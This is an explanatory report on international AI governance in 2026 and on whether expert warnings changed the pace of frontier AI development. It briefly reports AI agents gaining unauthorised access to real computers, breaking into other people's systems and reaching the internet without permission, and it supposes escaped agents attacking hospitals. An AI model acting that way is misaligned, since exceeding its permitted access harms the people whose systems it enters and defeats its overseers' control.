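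The United States and China still agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical announcements from both sides, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese wrote "AI". Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that officials had discussed early warnings in New York before the summit.

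Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents escaped from an American company's test and attacked Chinese hospitals, Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government, and a quick call from Washington could stop it from retaliating. But this only works if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency.

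By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Governments also can't warn each other about incidents they don't know about, and OpenAI took until September to disclose the summer's incidents on federal websites. A hotline would work much better if companies had to report incidents to their own governments within hours.

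Amodei welcomed the hotline, but he wants agreements that limit what AI companies do. ABC News reports that he ranks the options by difficulty. A ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compares the speed limit to treaties that capped the number of nuclear missiles. Those treaties show that rivals who distrust each other can agree to limits, but a limit on AI would be harder to verify. Satellites could count missile silos, whereas a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre.

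### The Paris Call and the UN's one-year deadline

On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a short appeal, reproduced in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They called for action because AI systems had recently gained unauthorised access to real computers and "leading scientists and executives" were warning that development could outpace control. They wanted mandatory testing before deployment, and asked UN members to explore setting up an international institution that could verify compliance and convene governments when models crossed capability thresholds.

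Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Five of the six governments that signed it on the first day had also backed the September appeal, but the new text was weaker on testing. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Companies signed the Paris Call but not the September appeal, which may explain the softer wording.

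At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres proposed a framework of shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models, allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he urged member states to develop it within a year.

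| | Paris Call | Guterres's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Six governments and ten companies on the first day; 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders two weeks later, according to Macron | None yet; he addressed it to all UN members |
| Notable absences | The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed by 10 November | Depends on who joins the talks |
| Duties of developers | Disclose models' abilities and known risks; be able to shut models down, even during training; support outside testing "where appropriate" | Not yet written |
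| Duties of governments | Protect whistleblowers; publish test results that aren't sensitive; work on a common evaluation framework | Negotiate the framework and set up independent oversight |
| Deadline | None | One year |
| Enforcement | None of its own; relies on national authorities | "Credible" oversight, with no stated penalties |

The shutdown promise is the most useful part of the Paris Call because it covers training and internal use, where European law is weakest. But *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, so each company can build a shutdown mechanism and decide for itself when to use it. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked enforcement power.

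Guterres's proposal is broader and much less certain. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline. The General Assembly can adopt a framework by majority vote, but its resolutions on such matters aren't binding. The Security Council can impose obligations on states, but the United States and China can each veto them. A treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it, and the US government has rejected global governance of AI outright.

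The UN can still give more countries a say. Guterres noted that 111 countries at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never taken part in a discussion of AI before. The UN's scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, warned in its preliminary report that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the leaders' calls at the General Assembly but wanted practical solutions.

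### How a promise becomes an obligation

Voluntary promises can become enforceable if legislators build on them. The safety frameworks that companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit had no legal force at the time. California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the EU's code calls for companies to have one. The summit was only partly responsible, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written their frameworks, but it made such frameworks look like normal practice, which makes it easier to pass rules based on them.

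The Paris Call could become binding in the same way. Macron argued in a message to the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept its principles in return for market access. The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, wanted small countries to be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and said this "has to be a condition of the sale". Barbados alone has little bargaining power over an AI company, but the EU has about 450 million people, and few companies would give up that many customers to avoid a safety test.

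Some developers might withhold their models from the EU for a while. Meta did so with a new model in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. President Trump has also threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies, so the Commission would risk a trade dispute if it recalled an American model. Even a successful recall would only stop Europeans from misusing the model or relying on it. The developer could keep training and using it in the United States, and if people lost control of it there, Europe would be in danger too.

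## Whether warnings have changed the pace of AI development

The 2023 pause letter did not make any frontier company stop training. In the autumn of 2026, companies interrupted some work over safety, but they kept releasing stronger models, and no published measure of capability shows a slowdown. Most of those measurements come from models trained before the latest pledges, so they can't yet show what effect the pledges have had.

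### Four ways to measure pace

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" means or how to put it into practice. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define it as controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability. To check whether that is happening, an outsider could look at four things:

- training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into the largest models
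- capability scores, from single tests or from an index that combines many of them, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- the time between one release and the next
- the time between the end of a model's training and its release.

Compute and capability can move apart because training methods improve:

effective compute = operations performed × efficiency of the method

A company that performs the same number of operations as last year, but needs only a third as many for the same result, has tripled its effective compute. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks efficiency gains explain a very large part of the recent acceleration.

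Release dates are a less direct measure of development inside a company. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. If it had waited a year instead of seven months, it could still have used the model internally and started on the next one. A company can also release small updates every month while its largest training run is on hold.

Even measures of capability give conflicting results. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record on perplexity, the measure of text prediction on which OpenAI wants to base shared limits (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own company's curve and pointed out that the measure does not account for reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*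 (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) was roughly the same, which would suggest little progress, but their capability scores were 127 and 149.

A company could also game a limit on perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but would score badly at predicting ordinary text.

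### After the 2023 pause letter

None of the leading laboratories had announced a pause by late September 2023, when the six months named in the pause letter ended. On 10 May Google released PaLM 2 and said it was already training a successor, Gemini. Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July, and Meta released Llama 2 a week later. The three released models were weaker than GPT-4, so the proposed pause did not cover them.

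In March 2023, an open letter asked all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Google probably did much of the training of such a system, Gemini Ultra, during those months. When it launched Gemini in December, Google said that Ultra, the largest version, beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Ultra took about 5 × 10^25 operations to train, more than twice as many as GPT-4.

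OpenAI came closest to doing what the letter's signatories asked. In April 2023 Altman said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. But he was correcting a claim in an early draft of the letter that OpenAI was training GPT-5, so he was describing an existing plan. By November he had told the Financial Times that OpenAI was working on GPT-5.

Elon Musk signed the letter and launched a new frontier AI company, xAI, less than four months later. He had registered the company about two weeks before the letter came out.

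Training compute kept growing at about its old rate, which Epoch AI put at four to five times a year between 2010 and 2024. By its estimates, GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and xAI's Grok 3, released 23 months later, took about 4.6 × 10^26. That is 22 times as many, or

22^(12/23) ≈ 5 times a year

This comparison alone cannot rule out a six-month pause. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a six-month delay would have left Grok 3 with a little under half the compute, and the estimates could be wrong by a similar factor. The dates of Gemini's training are much better evidence that the letter did not stop anyone.

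### Pledges and releases in autumn 2026

Companies made many more promises in 2026 than in 2023, and they kept releasing models between them.

| Date in 2026 | Pledges and interruptions | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| By 11 September | | OpenAI's Astra is on sale |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development; Altman and Musk agree | |
| Later in September | OpenAI begins an 11-day pause | |
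| By 17 November | | GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are available |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a six-week pretraining delay and stops the general release of new advanced models | |

The November date for the two newer models is when Epoch AI published its tests of them. OpenAI therefore released a stronger version of Astra less than ten weeks after Amodei's call.

Gaps between releases are easy to misread. In August, Siegler (2026) described the frontier as "sort of paused" in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* He suggested that the laboratories might be controlling their spending before selling shares to the public, might have run out of computing power, or might be afraid of what they were seeing. Whatever the reason, the lull was short, as Astra was on sale within about three weeks.

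The most detailed record of capability comes from OpenAI's perplexity data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 of the company's models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

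Three years of warnings had not kept OpenAI from speeding up. But the acceleration began months before anyone made that year's slowdown pledges, so we can infer much less from it about what happened after September.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter, gw, offers a less alarming explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the slow years were due to engineering trouble rather than caution.

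METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before has a similar alternative explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's scores did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have adopted the same training methods later, and AI's help in research may have played a smaller part than METR thinks.

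METR has also tried to explain why OpenAI's perplexity breaks from its trend when the ECI does not. Its hypothesis, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use a longer answer.

In October, Google DeepMind reported that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major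 factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. AI might contribute a lot to research while progress stays steady, if each improvement is getting harder to find. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant only the latest few weeks, or used a looser definition. But neither statement describes a company that is slowing down.

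OpenAI's two known pauses in 2026 were both partial and lasted 25 days in total. A delay that short would be almost impossible to detect from a few scattered data points. The pauses may therefore have slowed progress slightly, even though it was faster than in 2025.

### What the pledged delays would achieve

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, has estimated how long the pledges would delay dangerous capabilities. The group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), so it has a reason to find small measures inadequate.

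Its model has three stages, according to the podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* (2025). AI first automates coding, then research taste (judging which experiments are worth running), and an intelligence explosion follows. Two key milestones are a "superhuman AI researcher", which can fully automate AI research, and a "top-expert-dominating AI", which can automate nearly all white-collar work.

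*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates for Anthropic's delay and for Amodei's waiting periods. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an estimate for a different policy, which would limit companies to using 15% of their compute for capabilities research.

| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
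| 14-day wait, kept throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

Six weeks shrinks to a few days because research continues while the pretraining run waits. The company loses only the extra help that the new model would have given. Suppose researchers with the new model would work *s* times as fast as they do with the old one. A delay of *d* days then sets them back by

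*d* × (1 − 1/*s*) days

If the new model made research 6% faster (an invented figure), a 42-day delay would set research back by 42 × (1 − 1/1.06), or about 2.4 days. If it made research 25% faster, the setback would be 8.4 days. The actual setback is smaller if better training methods accumulate during the delay. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, gives this as a reason to delay the use of new models rather than their training.

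A waiting period is more effective because it applies to every new model, and delaying one model also delays the next. It also holds back more progress as AI takes over more of the research.

The total delay can therefore be longer than the wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The paper used the AI Futures Project's own model, so this is not independent confirmation.

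A compute cap works sooner than a deployment lag, since it takes resources away from research on the first day. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine the two, using the cap for an immediate slowdown and the lag for a lasting one.

The estimates for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Anthropic's own wait covers only models that "advance the frontier" and binds only Anthropic, so a rival that doesn't wait could reach both milestones on the original dates. Lifland also thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay, and stresses that the waiting-period figures are medians of very wide ranges.

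The forecasters first overestimated the pace of AI progress, then underestimated how much AI would speed it up. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the forecasters' 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, a figure later revised to about 75%. In August 2026, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. METR's estimate for Anthropic implied a speed-up of that size, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), although METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

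It is also unclear whether the acceleration will last. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research later. If it does, AI will help less with research, and waiting periods will achieve less.

These are reasons to distrust the dates. The ranking of the measures is more reliable because it depends mainly on whether research continues during the delay and whether the delay happens once or repeatedly.

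Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because Anthropic could lose ground to American rivals, which are rarely more than a few months behind. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei adds that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Anthropic leads a rival by three months, a six-week delay uses up about half of that lead. The delay can therefore weaken Anthropic's competitive position considerably while doing very little to postpone dangerous AI.

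A short delay may set an American AI developer back less against China than against its American rivals. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, which a few weeks' delay does not take away.

Anthropic's other pledge, to hold back new models from general release, might not slow research at all. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its chips among customers, safety research and capabilities research. In the model, moving chips to safety research delays new capabilities if the chips come from capabilities research, but not if they come from customers. By the same logic, a company with fewer new models to run for customers could use the spare chips to speed up its capabilities research.

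### When a warning deserves the credit

A company that slows down after a warning has not necessarily slowed down because of it. Four questions help to separate the two:

1. Timing: did the change follow the warning, and had the company not already planned it?
2. Stated reason: do the people who made the decision cite the warning? This is weak evidence alone, because citing it may be good publicity.
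3. Cost: did the company give up something that it would otherwise have kept?
4. Rival causes: would an incident, a chip shortage, a disappointing model or a new law have produced the same change?

The pace of AI development did not change after the 2023 letter. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 can't be attributed with confidence to expert warnings, because the company's own agents had just broken into other people's systems or reached the internet without permission.

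The clearest example of a warning having an effect is OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity data. Pachocki published the data ten weeks after Amodei's September essay, and he links to that essay when he gives the "urgency" of shared safety measures as his reason. He also admits that competitors now have a better idea of where OpenAI stands. OpenAI may instead have wanted to please future investors with a curve showing rapid progress, but a company with only that motive would hardly propose using the same curve to limit itself. Anthropic then published its own data, and Kaplan says that he was responding in kind. Amodei's warning therefore very probably helped to make two companies more open, though neither trained anything more slowly as a result.

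Anthropic's six-week delay may not have been a response to warnings. The timing is consistent with one, since the delay came 11 weeks after Amodei's call. As Lotz notes, the company announced it less than two weeks after its stock market debut, when most companies would avoid telling new shareholders about a delay. But Amodei says the company decided it needed a higher standard of alignment and security, and he doesn't credit any outside warning. He also gives such warnings himself, so Anthropic may have acted on a belief its leaders had held for years.

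Commenters on StanislavKrym's post suggested other reasons for the delay. Anthropic may have been between training runs anyway, or may have wanted to look responsible when the new Congress arrived in January. One commenter thought that Chinese companies had begun to fall behind because American ones had made their models harder to copy. If that is right, Anthropic had less to lose by delaying at about the time it chose to.

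Warnings may well have made the delay longer or more public, but the evidence doesn't support treating them as its main cause. Internal plans from before September would help determine how much the warnings mattered. If those plans show a run scheduled for November, with enough chips set aside and no concern about security, then the company changed its mind that autumn.

### Whether warnings sped AI up

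Some of the earliest warnings probably sped up AI development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was writing about the dangers of superhuman AI in the 2000s. In 2010 the founders of DeepMind met one of their first investors, Peter Thiel, through a conference Yudkowsky had helped start. Jaan Tallinn invested in DeepMind and later in Anthropic after Yudkowsky's writing persuaded him of the danger. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

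The evidence that warnings sped up AI development is stronger on the four questions than the evidence that they caused any slowdown in 2026. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic started the companies after the warnings, partly because they feared someone else's AI. Altman had some motive to tease a critic, but his account fits the founders' emails. Other causes also mattered, since Demis Hassabis had wanted to build intelligent machines for years and Google was investing heavily in machine learning before OpenAI existed. Without the warnings, someone would probably have built similar systems somewhat later, though nobody knows how much later.

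The argument that warnings attract investment by convincing investors of AI's power is weaker for the warnings since 2023. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out and two months before the pause letter. Investors had already seen a product that millions of people wanted, and would have known that AI was powerful without the statement about extinction.

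Fear of AI still helped some new companies raise money. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised that safe superintelligence would be its only product. It raised $1 billion within months, before it had a product. Investors may have been paying for Sutskever's record as a researcher more than for his concern about safety, but the result was another well-funded company trying to build superintelligence.

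Warnings also brought talented people into the field, and some of their safety work made AI more useful. In 2017 researchers including Amodei, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano wanted a way to give AI goals that are hard to write down. They showed how to train a system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. OpenAI later used the method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, a product people could talk to. ChatGPT's success set off the commercial race that the 2023 letter was meant to interrupt.
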